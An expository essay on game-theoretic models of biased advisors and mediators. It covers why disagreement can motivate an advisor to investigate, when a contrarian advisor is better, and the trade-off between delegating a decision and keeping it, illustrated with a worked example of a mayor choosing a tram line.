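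An earlier draft, Cukierman and Tommasi (1995), contains a simple referendum game, and the following numbers satisfy its conditions. A left-wing president can leave policy at 0 or ask voters to approve a move left to −1 or right to 1. In normal circumstances, which hold 80% of the time, the median voter's ideal policy is 0. Circumstances that only the president can see shift everyone's ideal left by 1.2 in 10% of cases and right by 1.2 in another 10%. The president's ideal is always 0.6 to the left of the median voter's, and everyone wants policy as close as possible to their own ideal.

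In normal circumstances the left-wing president's ideal is −0.6, so he proposes −1. He also proposes −1 when circumstances favour the left. A voter who sees this proposal puts the chance that it is justified at one in nine and rejects it. The president proposes 1 only when circumstances favour the right, which moves his ideal to 0.6. The voter is therefore certain that this proposal is justified and approves it. If a right-wing president proposed 1, the voter would put the chance at one in nine and reject it.

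A proposal is more than cheap talk, because the president has to live with the policy if it passes. If he proposed 1 in normal circumstances, the policy would be 1.6 from his ideal instead of 0.6. But he is credible only when he proposes a move to the right. When circumstances call for a move to the left, he can't get one approved, and Cukierman and Tommasi compare him to the boy who cried wolf. He would need someone from the right to endorse the move, just as the mayor needed the engineer who disliked her route.

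The effect depends on the change being large and rarely needed. If each kind of shift happened more than a third of the time, voters would have good reason to approve a left-wing proposal even from a left-wing president. If the shift were too small to outweigh the president's own leaning, he would never propose a move to the right. In a second version of the model, with elections instead of a referendum, moderate right-wing policies are more likely to come from the right-wing party, and only extreme ones are more likely to come from the left.

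In the election version, a left-wing party that moves right wins votes by coming closer to the median voter. The move also suggests that circumstances favour right-wing policies, which helps its rival. The first effect is larger if the party's internal politics vary more than outside circumstances do, because voters then attribute much of the move to the party itself.

Cukierman and Tommasi's examples include Carlos Menem, whose Peronist party had stood for protectionism before he opened Argentina's economy to the market, and Menachem Begin, an Israeli hawk who returned the Sinai to Egypt. They also cite a comparison of 13 cases. Right-wing governments had carried out market reforms in only three, and two of those governments were military dictatorships, which had less need to persuade voters. The comparison fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because it doesn't show how often governments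 of each kind tried and failed. They acknowledge that Margaret Thatcher's privatisations in Britain are a clear counterexample to any claim that only unlikely politicians can make large changes.

This kind of persuasion also requires a disagreement that facts could settle. Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, distinguish issues that depend on information, on which everyone could in principle agree, from issues that depend on values, on which they could not. In their model, politicians know which kind of issue they face, but voters don't. An unexpected endorsement can therefore persuade a voter who doubts that a policy will work, but it gives no reason for a change of mind to a voter who would oppose the policy even if it worked.

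### Mediators

In 1982 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, correctly warned Argentina's military rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands, but they did not believe him. In 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks with Slobodan Milosevic. According to a Russian source, the Russians told Milosevic to take the threat of a ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms.

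Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, attributes the difference to the mediators' sympathies. Haig favoured Britain, so he would have wanted Argentina to expect a fight whether or not one was coming. Russia favoured Serbia, so if it had thought NATO was bluffing, it would have had good reason to say so. Kydd notes that the Russian case is open to dispute, because another analyst argues that Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims by then and that the threat of invasion mattered little.

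Kydd also argues that a neutral mediator who only wants to prevent war will not be believed. An example in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay 2010) can be extended to show why. Country 1 demands a share of something worth 1, and Country 2 either accepts or fights. Country 1 would win a war 40% of the time, and fighting would cost it 0.1. Fighting would cost Country 2 either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only Country 2 knows which. Country 2 will accept a demand of up to 0.5 if its cost is low and up to 0.9 if its cost is high. Country 1 expects to get 0.6 if it demands 0.9 and 0.5 if it demands 0.5, so it demands 0.9, and there is war half the time.

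We can now add a mediator whose own information about Country 2 is right 70% of the time. If Country 1 believed him, it would demand 0.9 when he said "they will give way" and 0.5 when he said "they will fight". The larger demand would still carry a 30% risk of war, while the smaller one would carry none, so a mediator who cared only about peace would always say "they will fight". Country 1 would ignore him, and the risk of war would stay at 50%.

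Suppose instead that the mediator loses 1 if there is a war but gains k times whatever share Country 1 gets. If his information is that Country 2 will give way, he reports it honestly only if k is above 1.2, because otherwise the larger share isn't worth the risk to him. If his information is that Country 2 will fight, he reports it honestly only if k is below 14. Above 14, he would urge Country 1 to take a gamble it would refuse if it knew what he knew. Country 1's own preferences correspond to a k of 10, so a mediator who shares them is believable. With an honest mediator, the risk of war falls from 50% to 15%. An earlier draft, Kydd (2002), finds the same pattern in a more general model, in which the mediator must favour the listener, but not too strongly.

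The credible mediator is therefore the listener's ally. The same inference explains why the mayor needed an engineer who disagreed with her. She is in NATO's position, because the listener who needs convincing is the council. The anti-A engineer leans against her but shares the council's leaning, as Russia shared Serbia's. When either recommends giving way, the listener knows that the advisor would have preferred to recommend the opposite. According to Kydd, NATO sought a mediator biased against itself for this reason.

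The neutral engineer could still persuade a moderately doubtful council, but Kydd's neutral mediator persuades nobody. Although the mediator is neutral about who gets what, he wants every listener to make concessions, and this biases what he says. Fey and Ramsay note that a mediator who also had no preference between war and peace, and who knew Country 2's cost, could tell the truth and prevent the war.

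A country that is ready to fight has reason to accept a mediator who favours its opponent, since he will probably tell the opponent so and be believed. A country that is bluffing would rather refuse him, but it has to accept him too if refusing looks like an attempt to hide weakness. Kydd points out that this depends on how others interpret a refusal, since even a bluffing country would refuse if they took it as a sign of strength.

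The mediator must also know something that the listener does not. Fey and Ramsay prove that a mediator who learns everything he knows from the two sides cannot improve on what they could achieve by talking directly, whatever his bias. A country that would exaggerate its resolve to its opponent will exaggerate it to any mediator the opponent believes. Kydd adds that a mediator close to one side may know little about the other. Haig's long association with British officials helped him judge that Britain would fight, but it probably also contributed to the sympathy for Britain that made the Argentines doubt him.

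## Disagreement as a reason to investigate harder

In the models so far, the advisor already has his information or the decision-maker pays for it. An advisor who must do unpaid research to get it may not bother. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, showed that in that case a decision-maker can do better with someone who disagrees with her than with an ally. In their model, the dissenting advisor is no more able than the ally and finds research just as hard, but he is useful because he works harder at it.

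### The length of the line

Suppose the mayor has decided to build the tram and must choose how long to make the line. Let 0 stand for the planned length, with other lengths measured in kilometres above or below it. The mayor's beliefs about the right length, ω, follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The engineer's beliefs follow the same curve but with mean μ, so μ measures their difference of opinion. They want the same thing, since each loses (a − ω)² if the line has length a. Both know that they disagree, and neither takes the other's opinion as a reason to change their own.

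The engineer can try to obtain a passenger survey. He chooses his probability of success, p, up to 0.9, at a cost of 2p². If he succeeds, he gets a result s equal to ω plus a random error with variance 1. The survey is verifiable evidence, so he can hide it but not alter it. The mayor can't observe how hard he tried, and she can't pay him by results. Che and Kartik allow other variances and many other cost functions; the numbers here are illustrative.

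Anyone who sees the survey moves from their prior mean towards s. The weight on s is ρ, the variance of the prior divided by the sum of the two variances. Here ρ = ½, so the mayor would choose s/2 and the engineer would want s/2 + μ/2. The survey therefore halves their disagreement.

Che and Kartik prove that the ally is uniquely best whenever effort, and so the chance of success, is fixed. The disagreement that remains can give any other engineer a reason to hide a result. Suppose μ = 1 and the survey result is −1. If the mayor saw the result, she would shorten the line by half a kilometre, but the engineer would now want the planned length. She will stay close to the plan if he says that he found nothing, so he hides the result. An ally never has a reason to do so. If every engineer had a 12.5% chance of getting a survey, the ally would lower the mayor's expected loss by 0.063, and the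 engineer with μ = 1 by only 0.049.

### When everyone sees the findings

To see what disagreement does to effort, suppose first that any survey becomes public, so the engineer cannot hide it.

Without a survey, an ally expects a loss of 1, the variance of ω. A survey reduces the variance to 0.5, so he gains 0.5 from having one. An engineer with μ = 1 thinks the mayor's plan is a kilometre too short, so without a survey he expects a loss equal to the variance plus the square of that error, 1 + 1 = 2. With a survey, the two of them would still disagree by half a kilometre, so his expected loss is 0.5 + 0.5² = 0.75, and he gains 1.25.

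In general, the gain from investigating is

(σ₀² − σ̃²) + μ² − ((1 − ρ)μ)²,

where σ₀² is the variance of ω before the survey and σ̃² is the variance after it. The first bracket is the reduction in uncertainty, which is worth the same to every engineer. The remaining terms are the persuasion motive. They are zero for an ally and grow with the square of the disagreement.

The engineer's cost is 2p², so he raises p until the marginal cost, 4p, equals his gain. The ally chooses p = 0.125, and the engineer with μ = 1 chooses about 0.31. The mayor values a survey at 0.5 whoever obtains it, so her expected gain is about 0.06 with the ally and about 0.16 with the engineer.

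Each expects the survey to support their own opinion. The engineer thinks that s will be 1 on average, and that the mayor will therefore add half a kilometre on average. The mayor thinks that s will be 0 on average, and that the engineer is probably wasting his time trying to change her mind. She benefits from his optimism even though she doesn't share it. If he is right about the mean, she benefits even more, because a survey is then worth 1.25 to her as well.

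Kartik, Lee and Suen proved a general version of this result in *Information Validates the Prior* (2020). Under certain conditions, when two people disagree, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other's estimate closer to their own on average. This always holds when there are only two possibilities, as with routes A and B. For example, the mayor gives A a probability of 0.65 and the councillor gives it 0.35. If both can read the four-grade survey itself, the councillor expects it to lower the mayor's probability to 0.59 on average, and the mayor expects it to raise the councillor's to 0.41.

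With more than two possibilities, two conditions are needed to ensure that each person expects a survey to move the other towards their own view. One person's beliefs must lean consistently towards higher values than the other's, and higher survey results must consistently favour higher values. Bell curves of equal width meet both conditions. With less regular evidence, a person can expect a survey to move an opponent the wrong way, and the wish to persuade could then discourage research.

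Che and Kartik use Galileo as a historical example. He believed that the earth moved, and most of his contemporaries thought this absurd because a falling stone lands directly below where it was dropped. To answer them, he described an observer in the cabin of a smoothly sailing ship, who cannot tell from inside whether the ship is moving. Che and Kartik suggest that someone with his unpopular view had more reason than others to look for that argument.

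### When the advisor can keep quiet

Now suppose that only the engineer sees the survey and that he can claim to have none. With μ = 1, he hides a result whenever hiding it would lead the mayor to choose a length closer to the one the engineer wants.

The engineer shows the mayor any result that favours a longer line, as well as very bad results. If s = −3, he accepts that the line should be 1 kilometre shorter than planned. If he shows her the survey, she will cut 1.5 kilometres, half a kilometre more than he wants, but if he hides it, she will cut almost nothing, which he thinks is worse. He hides results between −2.18 and −0.18. The mayor expects 39% of surveys to fall in this range, while the engineer expects only 19%, because he thinks the evidence will mostly support him.

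The mayor knows all this, so she makes an adverse inference when he reports nothing. Most silent engineers have no survey, but there is an 18% chance that this one is hiding a result. Hidden results average about −1, and if she knew he was hiding one, she would shorten the line by half a kilometre. So she shortens it by 18% of that, or about 90 metres. She would not change the plan if an ally reported nothing.

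This inference makes silence worse for an engineer who wants a longer line. Without a survey, he now expects the mayor's line to be 1.09 kilometres shorter than he wants, instead of 1 kilometre, which raises his gain from a survey by 0.19. The option of hiding an unwelcome result adds another 0.03. His total gain therefore rises from 1.25 to about 1.47, and he raises p from 0.31 to 0.37.

The mayor gains about 0.028 from the extra effort and loses about 0.040 from the hidden results. She does slightly worse than she would if the findings were public, but still more than twice as well as she would with an ally.

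| Length the engineer expects to be right | p, public findings | Mayor's gain, public findings | p, private findings | Mayor's gain, private findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned (ally) | 0.13 | 0.063 | 0.13 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 km longer | 0.17 | 0.086 | 0.18 | 0.085 |
| 1 km longer | 0.31 | 0.156 | 0.37 | 0.144 |

The harder the mayor thinks the engineer has searched, the more suspicious she is of his silence, which gives him more reason to search. Che and Kartik therefore cannot rule out several equilibria for the same advisor, with different levels of effort. They compare advisors by each one's highest-effort equilibrium, where a greater difference of opinion always means more effort.

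### Why a small disagreement beats none

An advisor who disagrees more investigates harder but also conceals more, so greater disagreement could do more harm than good. But Che and Kartik prove that some small difference of opinion is always better than none, however imprecise the survey.

This is because the harm from concealment grows more slowly at first than the benefit from extra effort. When μ is small, the extra effort from the persuasion motive is proportional to μ², and in the tram example it is worth about 0.094μ² to the mayor. The engineer hides results in a range of width 2μ, so the chance of a result falling there is roughly proportional to μ. Hiding a result moves the mayor's choice by no more than μ, so her loss is at most about μ². Multiplying that loss by the chance of concealment gives an expected loss proportional to μ³, or about 0.024μ³ in this example. At μ = 0.1, the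 benefit from the extra effort is about forty times the loss from concealment.

There is only one equilibrium when μ is close to 0, so the proof does not depend on choosing a convenient one. But it does not establish how much disagreement is best. If findings are public, or if the survey settles the question completely, nobody hides anything and the decision-maker should choose the most extreme advisor available. Otherwise the best amount of disagreement depends on the costs and variances, and she has to weigh effort against concealment in each case.

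### When the advisor wants something different

The shop owner and the tram enthusiast in the earlier examples had a preference bias, which does not create the persuasion motive. Suppose an engineer has the same beliefs as the mayor but always wants the line to be b kilometres longer than she does. He expects her choice to be b kilometres too short with or without a survey, because he has no reason to think the result will favour him. If findings are public, his gain is 0.5 whatever b is, so he works exactly as hard as an ally.

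When the engineer can hide his findings, the adverse inference gives him some reason to work, but he also withholds evidence. At the same level of effort, an engineer with b = 0.5 would hide the same results as one with μ = 1, because after seeing a survey each wants the line half a kilometre longer than the mayor does. But he chooses p = 0.15 instead of 0.37. The mayor gains 0.059, slightly less than the 0.063 she gains from an ally.

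When an advisor's preference bias is small, the benefit from extra effort and the harm from concealment both grow with the cube of the bias, so either can be larger. In a numerical example from Che and Kartik, the decision-maker's payoff falls and then recovers as the bias grows, and she does better than with an ally only when the bias exceeds about 1.4. That is twice the standard deviation of her own uncertainty about the right decision, so the advisor would have to want something far outside what she considers likely.

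A preference bias matters more when it comes with a difference of opinion. With public findings and both kinds of bias, the engineer's gain in the tram example is

0.5 + 0.75μ² + bμ.

The last term is positive when his beliefs and preferences point the same way. For example, an engineer might want the line to be half a kilometre longer than the mayor does. If he also expects the right length to be 1 kilometre above the plan, his gain is 1.75, because the plan is far from the length he wants and he expects the survey to move her towards it. If he expects the right length to be 1 kilometre below the plan, his gain is only 0.75, because he expects the survey to favour a shorter line even though he prefers a longer one than she does. Che and Kartik call the engineer a "zealot" in the first case and a "skeptic" in the second.

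The zealot obtains a survey 44% of the time and the sceptic 19%. If findings are public, the mayor should prefer the zealot. If they are private, the sceptic has an advantage, because his two biases can cancel. With these numbers, once he has seen a survey, his wish for a longer line exactly offsets his expectation of a shorter one, so he wants the same length as the mayor and hides nothing. He also works harder than an ally, who obtains a survey only 12.5% of the time.

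Che and Kartik note that a decision-maker with a wide enough choice of advisors could exploit this. She would choose someone whose opinion differs strongly from hers and whose preferences are biased in the opposite direction, by just enough to remove any reason to conceal evidence. An engineer who expected the right length to be 2 kilometres above the plan, but preferred it 1 kilometre shorter than the evidence warranted, would obtain a survey 37.5% of the time and always show it to her. Such advisors may be hard to find, because the decision-maker would need to know both biases precisely.

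### Handing over the decision

A mayor who wants her engineer to take more initiative might let him decide the length. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the standard argument. In its model, a boss and a subordinate both investigate a set of possible projects. The subordinate would get a benefit b from his favourite project and a fraction β of that from the boss's favourite. With probability E, the boss learns enough to choose for herself. If neither learns anything, no project goes ahead and both get 0.

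If the boss keeps the authority, the subordinate's research matters only when the boss learns nothing herself, so being informed is worth (1 − E)b to him. If he has the authority, he can always use what he learns, and he can still adopt her suggestion if he learns nothing, so being informed is worth (1 − βE)b. With E = 0.4 and β = 0.5, delegation raises this value from 0.6b to 0.8b if the boss's own effort stays the same. In exchange for the subordinate's extra effort, the boss gives up control over the choice.

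Che and Kartik reach the opposite conclusion because something must be built even if nobody finds any evidence. Suppose the mayor delegates the decision to the engineer with μ = 1, and findings are public. If there is a survey, delegation makes him better off by 0.25, because he no longer has to accept the mayor's interpretation of it. If there is no survey, delegation makes him better off by 1, because he builds the longer line he wanted. His gain from a survey therefore falls from 1.25 to 0.5, the same as an ally's, and he cuts his effort from 0.31 to 0.125 because he no longer has anyone to persuade. Che and Kartik call this complacency.

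If the mayor delegates the decision, she also bears the consequences of the advisor's choices. By her own estimate, her expected loss is 1.84 if she delegates, 0.84 if she keeps the decision, and 1 if she has no advisor.

Aghion and Tirole acknowledge in a footnote that delegation can reduce effort if the subordinate has a favourite project that he could adopt without investigating. They answer that the boss would forbid that project in advance or keep a veto over it. Either remedy is harder to use in the tram example, because the longer line may turn out to be right. The mayor could forbid the longer line unless the engineer showed her evidence, but then he would again have to persuade her.

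Che and Kartik also let the decision-maker do her own research. If she then delegates the decision to her advisor, she works harder, because she now has to persuade him, while he works less. If findings are public, she still does better by keeping the decision, however much they disagree. If findings are private, either choice could be better with a given advisor, since he may hide what he knows if she keeps control. But a decision-maker who can choose her advisor should keep the decision and pick someone who disagrees with her slightly. If she had to delegate, she should choose an ally.

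If the advisor has only a preference bias and his findings are public, delegating the decision to him doesn't change how hard he investigates, so the decision-maker gives up control and gains nothing. Delegation did better in the cheap-talk model of quantities because the advisor there already knew the right answer but could not prove it, whereas here he can prove what he finds but needs an incentive to investigate.

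A decision-maker can still benefit from disagreement when she delegates the decision. Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022), in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, find that when the choice is between separate options, she can gain by delegating to someone who is less sure than she is which option is best. His uncertainty leads him to investigate, even though he doesn't need to persuade anyone.

### What the argument depends on

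The persuasion motive requires an advisor and a decision-maker who openly disagree and continue to do so. Ilinov and colleagues note that two people who start from the same beliefs, and differ only in what they have since learned, cannot both know that they disagree, because each would treat the other's opinion as evidence and adjust. Suppose the engineer expects a longer line to be right because he has seen other cities build lines that were too short. He can tell the mayor about those cities, and she should move towards his view before he does any survey. Only the disagreement that remains after this conversation gives him a reason to work.

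Che and Kartik defend the assumption by pointing to long-running public disputes, such as those over the seriousness of global warming. They argue that people may start with different beliefs just as they start with different preferences, or may interpret the same public information differently. That seems reasonable, but the decision-maker may not be able to tell an advisor with a stubborn opinion from one with a preference bias by what they show her, because both can hide exactly the same evidence. The difference matters to her because only the advisor with the stubborn opinion puts in extra effort from the persuasion motive.

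A decision-maker might instead keep an ally and pretend to disagree with him. Che and Kartik suggest that playing devil's advocate can work, but only if the ally is unsure what she really thinks, because he has no need to convince her if he knows she already agrees with him.

The argument also assumes that the advisor cannot freely forge evidence. If he could, the mayor would have no reason to believe a survey he showed her, and doing the research would not help him persuade her. Che and Kartik argue that the result still holds if falsification is possible but difficult, and more difficult with precise evidence than with vague evidence. The mayor would then trust a precise survey more, particularly from someone who disagrees with her, and the advisor would have another reason to produce one. Kartik and colleagues show that, under reasonable conditions, better information from other sources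 also reduces an advisor's gain from falsifying his own, because he expects it to pull the mayor back towards the truth.

The mayor must also be willing to change her mind. Suppose she has a confirmation bias and is more likely to ignore a survey the more it surprises her. An engineer who strongly disagrees with her expects his surveys to surprise her, so he expects her to ignore many of them and has less reason to do them. Che and Kartik conclude that she should then avoid the most extreme advisors, even when findings are public. Moderate disagreement still helps her if her bias is not too strong.

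Doubts about the advisor's competence have the same effect, even if the mayor is rational. If she is unsure whether the engineer can run a survey properly, a very surprising result will make her think less of him and only partly change her view of the tram. Che and Kartik infer that decision-makers should appoint advisors closer to their own opinions when the advisors' expertise is less well established. This limits where the model applies in practice, because an advisor who disagrees sharply is also most likely to seem incompetent when he reports his findings.

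Ilinov and colleagues raise a different objection. In Che and Kartik's model, an advisor can choose only how hard to look for one kind of evidence, but a real advisor can often choose what to look for. Ilinov and colleagues think an advisor who disagreed would then probably collect different evidence, chosen to persuade, but not necessarily more evidence. They do not prove this, but it is a serious doubt. For example, an engineer who wants a longer line could survey the suburbs at its far end but not the city centre. The survey would be genuine, but the mayor would learn less from it than the model predicts.

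### Paying for effort instead

Che and Kartik assume that the decision-maker cannot tie pay to effort or findings, as is often the case with politicians, judges and civil servants. A fixed fee for taking the job does not change their result much. Some disagreement is still best if the decision-maker cares more about the decision, relative to money, than her advisors do, or if advisors expect her to replace anyone who refuses the job with someone closer to her opinion. In the tram example with public findings, the engineer with μ = 1 would work without a fee, because he would rather do the survey himself than leave it to someone closer to the decision-maker's opinion who would put in less effort.

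A decision-maker who can pay her advisor by results may not need him to disagree with her. *Buying Opinions* (2022) studies advice that nobody can verify. It finds that payment alone can get her the best possible outcome if the advisor does not mind risk and one of three other conditions holds: she does not ask him to learn too much, his research is cheap enough, or she can impose large enough penalties.

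When penalties are limited, paying an advisor to do research creates a bias of its own. *Contracting for Research* (Häfner and Taylor, 2018) models an advisor who has no stake in a project and reports how likely it is to succeed. His client then decides how much to invest. To make him do the research, she pays him a bonus if he reports good news and the project succeeds, or if he reports bad news and it fails. But more investment makes success more likely, so he can increase his chance of a bonus by exaggerating mildly good news, which leads her to invest more, or mildly bad news, which leads her to invest less.

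The client can keep the advisor honest by adding a fixed payment that is larger for weaker claims. This is expensive, so she also commits to treating all claims above a certain strength alike, and so gives up some of the information she has paid for.

*On young Turks and yes men* (Häfner and Taylor, 2022) finds that the direction of the distortion depends on the cost of the project. When the cost is high, the advisor wants to overstate the strength of his findings, and the client should ignore the extreme recommendations of a "young Turk". When the cost is low, he wants to understate them, and she should ignore the mild recommendations of a "yes man". He does not want to misreport whether the news is good or bad in either case.

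A decision-maker can also motivate an ally to investigate by limiting the ally's options. Szalay (2005), in *The Economics of Clear Advice*, studies an agent who shares his principal's opinion and makes the decision for her. If she removes the compromise options, he can no longer choose a safe middle course when he knows little, so he investigates more. The mayor could let an ally lengthen or shorten the line but not keep to the plan. He would then have a stronger reason to find out which change was right, although she would regret the rule whenever the plan was correct.

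## With or against the decision-maker's leaning in yes-or-no decisions

When the mayor chooses the length of a tram line and sees every finding, an engineer who just wants a longer line works no harder than an ally. In a yes-or-no decision, evidence can change the mayor's choice in only one direction. If she already intends to build, a finding can either stop her or leave her plan unchanged. An engineer who opposes the tram therefore has a reason to do research, and one who supports it has little.

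*When Is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?* (Evans and Reiche, 2023) compares a contrarian advisor with a conformist and finds that neither is always better. If the advisor already knows the facts, which type is better depends on which facts are likely. The contrarian is better if the advisor can obtain only rough information, or if he has evidence he can show.

### When the advisor already knows the facts

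In the yes-or-no tram model, building the tram is worth 0.2 + ε to the mayor and a + ε to the engineer who advises her. Only the engineer knows ε, which is between −1 and 1. Suppose the mayor can ask either a contrarian engineer with a = −0.2 or a conformist with a = 0.6, so that each one's a is 0.4 away from her 0.2. The contrarian recommends the tram only if ε is at least 0.2, and the conformist recommends it if ε is at least −0.6.

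The contrarian gives her bad advice only when ε is between −0.2 and 0.2, where he opposes a tram that she would want. The conformist does so only when ε is between −0.6 and −0.2, where he supports a tram that she would not want. Her loss from a mistake is the distance between ε and her cut-off of −0.2, so bad advice from either advisor can cause a loss of any size up to 0.4.

The two advisors differ in how likely they are to make those mistakes. The contrarian makes a mistake of size x when ε is −0.2 + x, and the conformist when ε is −0.2 − x. The contrarian's value of ε is always nearer to 0, the centre of the distribution. If every value of ε is equally likely, the two advisors are equally good. The contrarian makes more mistakes if values near the centre are more likely than values far from it (a single-peaked distribution), and the conformist makes more if the distribution has two peaks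 far from the centre (a bimodal one).

The table gives the mayor's expected payoff for three symmetric distributions. In the first, values become steadily less likely from 0 toward either end, and in the last they become steadily more likely.

| Most likely values of ε | No advice | Ally | Contrarian, a = −0.2 | Conformist, a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.20 | 0.285 | 0.213 | 0.243 |
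| All equally likely | 0.20 | 0.360 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| Near −1 and 1 | 0.20 | 0.435 | 0.427 | 0.397 |

A single peak describes a project that will probably turn out much as expected. The mayor would usually be right to build, and the contrarian talks her out of many mildly worthwhile trams. He misleads her 36% of the time, compared with 24% for the conformist. The shop owner, with a = −0.4, is an even worse advisor. If she followed his advice, she would get 0.144, less than she gets without advice, so she would ignore him.

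A distribution with two peaks represents a project that will probably be either a triumph or a disaster, perhaps because its success depends on whether a large employer moves to the suburb at the end of the line. Middling trams are then rare, so the contrarian seldom gets to block one. He misleads the decision-maker 4% of the time, while the conformist misleads her 16% of the time by supporting trams that turn out badly.

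This result holds only if the peaks are far enough apart. If both were closer to the centre than the mayor's cut-off, the conformist could again be the better advisor. An ally is better than either of them in all three rows, so the result matters only to a decision-maker who has no ally to ask.

Evans and Reiche find the same ranking when the advisor starts out ignorant but can acquire precise information at almost no cost. This makes sense because such an advisor can learn the value of ε almost exactly, and so ends up in nearly the same position as one who knew it from the start.

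### When the advisor has to investigate

Suppose instead that the engineer can buy only a rough test, which shows whether ε is above or below 0. Under the single-peaked distribution, which favoured the conformist, ε averages ⅓ after a good result and −⅓ after a bad one.

The conformist would want the tram even after a bad result, since it would still be worth 0.6 − 0.33 = 0.27 to him. The test can't change his mind, so he won't pay anything for it. The contrarian would want the tram after a good result but not after a bad one, so he will pay up to 0.067 for the test. The mayor would agree with the contrarian after either result, because neither result falls between his cut-off and hers. If he runs the test, her expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.27.

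The same reasoning applies beyond this example. When two advisors are equally far from the mayor on opposite sides, the contrarian is always closer to being undecided, because his dislike of the tram offsets some of the reasons for building it that they both accept. Evans and Reiche conclude that when only coarse information is available, the contrarian acquires more of it on average and is therefore better for the decision-maker.

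A contrarian in their sense is an advisor who is less keen on the tram than the mayor is. An engineer with a = 0.1 therefore counts as one, even though he would also build without further information. This definition matters when comparing their result with two others that seem to contradict it.

Dur and Swank (2005), in *Producing and manipulating information*, use the same payoffs but let the advisor choose how hard to study the project. Greater effort raises the chance, π, that his study reveals ε. Otherwise the study produces a random number that nobody can tell from a real finding. The mayor sees only the advisor's recommendation. Dur and Swank show that effort is highest for an advisor with a = 0, who has no leaning. An advisor with a strong leaning expects to recommend the same thing whatever he finds, so learning ε is worth less to him.

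The mayor therefore has to balance effort against honesty. The engineer with a = 0 works hardest, but only the mayor's ally recommends exactly what the mayor would choose if she saw the study. Dur and Swank prove that if the mayor leans towards building, her best advisor is someone in between, who also leans towards building but less strongly. If she has no leaning, her ally is also the hardest worker, so she should choose him.

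To put numbers on this, let all values of ε be equally likely and let the engineer's effort cost him π²/6.

| Advisor | Chance that his study is informative | Mayor's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ally, a = 0.2 | 69% | 0.286 |
| Slightly less keen, a = 0.1 | 74% | 0.294 |
| No leaning, a = 0 | 75% | 0.288 |
| Contrarian, a = −0.2 | 69% | 0.228 |
| Conformist, a = 0.6 | 0% | 0.200 |

The best advisor has a of about 0.1, but he is only slightly better than the ally. The loss from going too far is much larger than this gain. The contrarian with a = −0.2 works exactly as hard as the ally, because he is equally far from being undecided, but he often opposes trams that the mayor would want. The conformist does no research and tells her to build, which she would have done anyway.

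Ilinov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about differences of opinion. In their simplest case, an expert either makes a fixed effort and learns the whole truth, or learns nothing. The expert most willing to make that effort is the one who gives each option an even chance, so he serves the decision-maker at least as well as any other. In their full model, the expert can also choose what kind of information to collect. The effort this takes is proportional to how much it reduces his uncertainty, measured by entropy, a standard measure of how spread out beliefs are. The best expert then leans the same way as the decision-maker, but is less sure.

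Suppose the mayor is choosing between routes A and B and puts the probability that A is better at 0.8. Research costs enough that an engineer stops when he is 90% sure of either route. An engineer who shares the mayor's view starts at 0.8, so he needs little evidence to settle on A but a lot to settle on B. He recommends A 98% of the time when A is better, but B only 56% of the time when B is better. An engineer who starts at 0.5 is right 90% of the time, whichever route is better.

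The mayor estimates that each of these two engineers gives her a 90% chance of choosing correctly. An engineer who starts with a ⅔ probability that A is better gives her a 92% chance. With two options, the model implies that the best engineer's odds are the square root of hers. She thinks A is four times as likely as B to be better, so she should ask someone who thinks it is twice as likely.

Ilinov and colleagues prove that the best expert is the same whether the decision-maker hands over the decision or asks for a recommendation and decides herself. They also show that she could get the same result by choosing an expert with suitably different preferences or by paying an expert according to which option he chooses. Choosing an expert with a different opinion costs her nothing, and they find it usually works better than forbidding some options.

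In both models the best advisor is a mild contrarian by Evans and Reiche's definition, so the direction of bias is the same in all three results. A conformist is also a poor investigator in all three. But in Dur and Swank's model and in that of Ilinov and colleagues, an advisor who goes far beyond neutrality investigates less and reports less honestly.

### When the advisor can show his evidence

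The limit on how far to go disappears if the advisor can prove what he has found. Suppose the engineer may or may not have a verifiable report that reveals ε. All values of ε are again equally likely, and the mayor builds if he shows her nothing.

The conformist hides any report with ε between −0.6 and −0.2, because she would cancel the tram if she saw it and he wants it built. Any report he has falls in this range with 20% probability, and each one he hides leaves her worse off by 0.2 on average. The contrarian would like to hide reports with ε between −0.2 and 0.2, since he opposes those trams and she would want them. But hiding such a report doesn't help him, because she builds anyway. He shows her every report that would change her mind, so his evidence is as useful to her as an ally's.

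The mayor's suspicion limits the damage that the conformist can do. If she were more than about 83% sure that he had a report, she would not build the tram when he showed her nothing. Below that level, he can still get the tram by staying silent. Evans and Reiche reach the same general conclusion, that a contrarian is better when information is verifiable because he has less reason to hide unfavourable evidence.

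Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) describe a similar reversal in a person's choice of news sources. A source can be biased by commission, where it makes misleading reports, or by omission, where it leaves information out. Someone who wants to be right should choose a source biased towards her prior leaning if the bias is by commission, and against it if the bias is by omission. A source that opposes her leaning may leave out facts that support it, but those facts would not have changed her choice.

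The contrarian also has more reason to look for evidence, because the more an engineer dislikes the tram, the more he gains from being able to stop it. In the example, the mayor will cancel the tram if she sees a report with ε below −0.2, which is true of 40% of possible reports. A report is worth 0.04 to the conformist, 0.16 to the ally, 0.32 to the contrarian and 0.40 to the shop owner.

This is why Dur and Swank (2003), an earlier version of their paper, reverses its recommendation when information is verifiable. A policy maker who favours a project should appoint an advisor who strongly opposes it, because he can stop it only by finding evidence that convinces her. The mayor should pick the shop owner, or someone even more hostile. The recommendation changes back if she can verify what a study found but not how good the study was. An advisor who always has some finding to show can still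 conceal the ones he dislikes, which has the same effect as being free to misreport them.

In *Costly Expertise*, Gerardi and Yariv (2007) rule out concealment by assuming that everyone sees the expert's finding, which is either favourable or unfavourable. Nobody sees how much work went into it. The decision-maker must continue or abort a project that is equally likely to be great or inferior. She leans towards aborting, because she minds continuing an inferior project more than dropping a great one. Experts differ in how much they mind each mistake.

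If she hires only one expert, his bias makes no difference. Better research reduces his chance of causing each mistake by the same amount, so he has the same total stake in being accurate however he divides his concern between them. An expert who does no research still produces a guess that looks like a finding, and she acts on it, whereas in the previous example she would have followed her own leaning.

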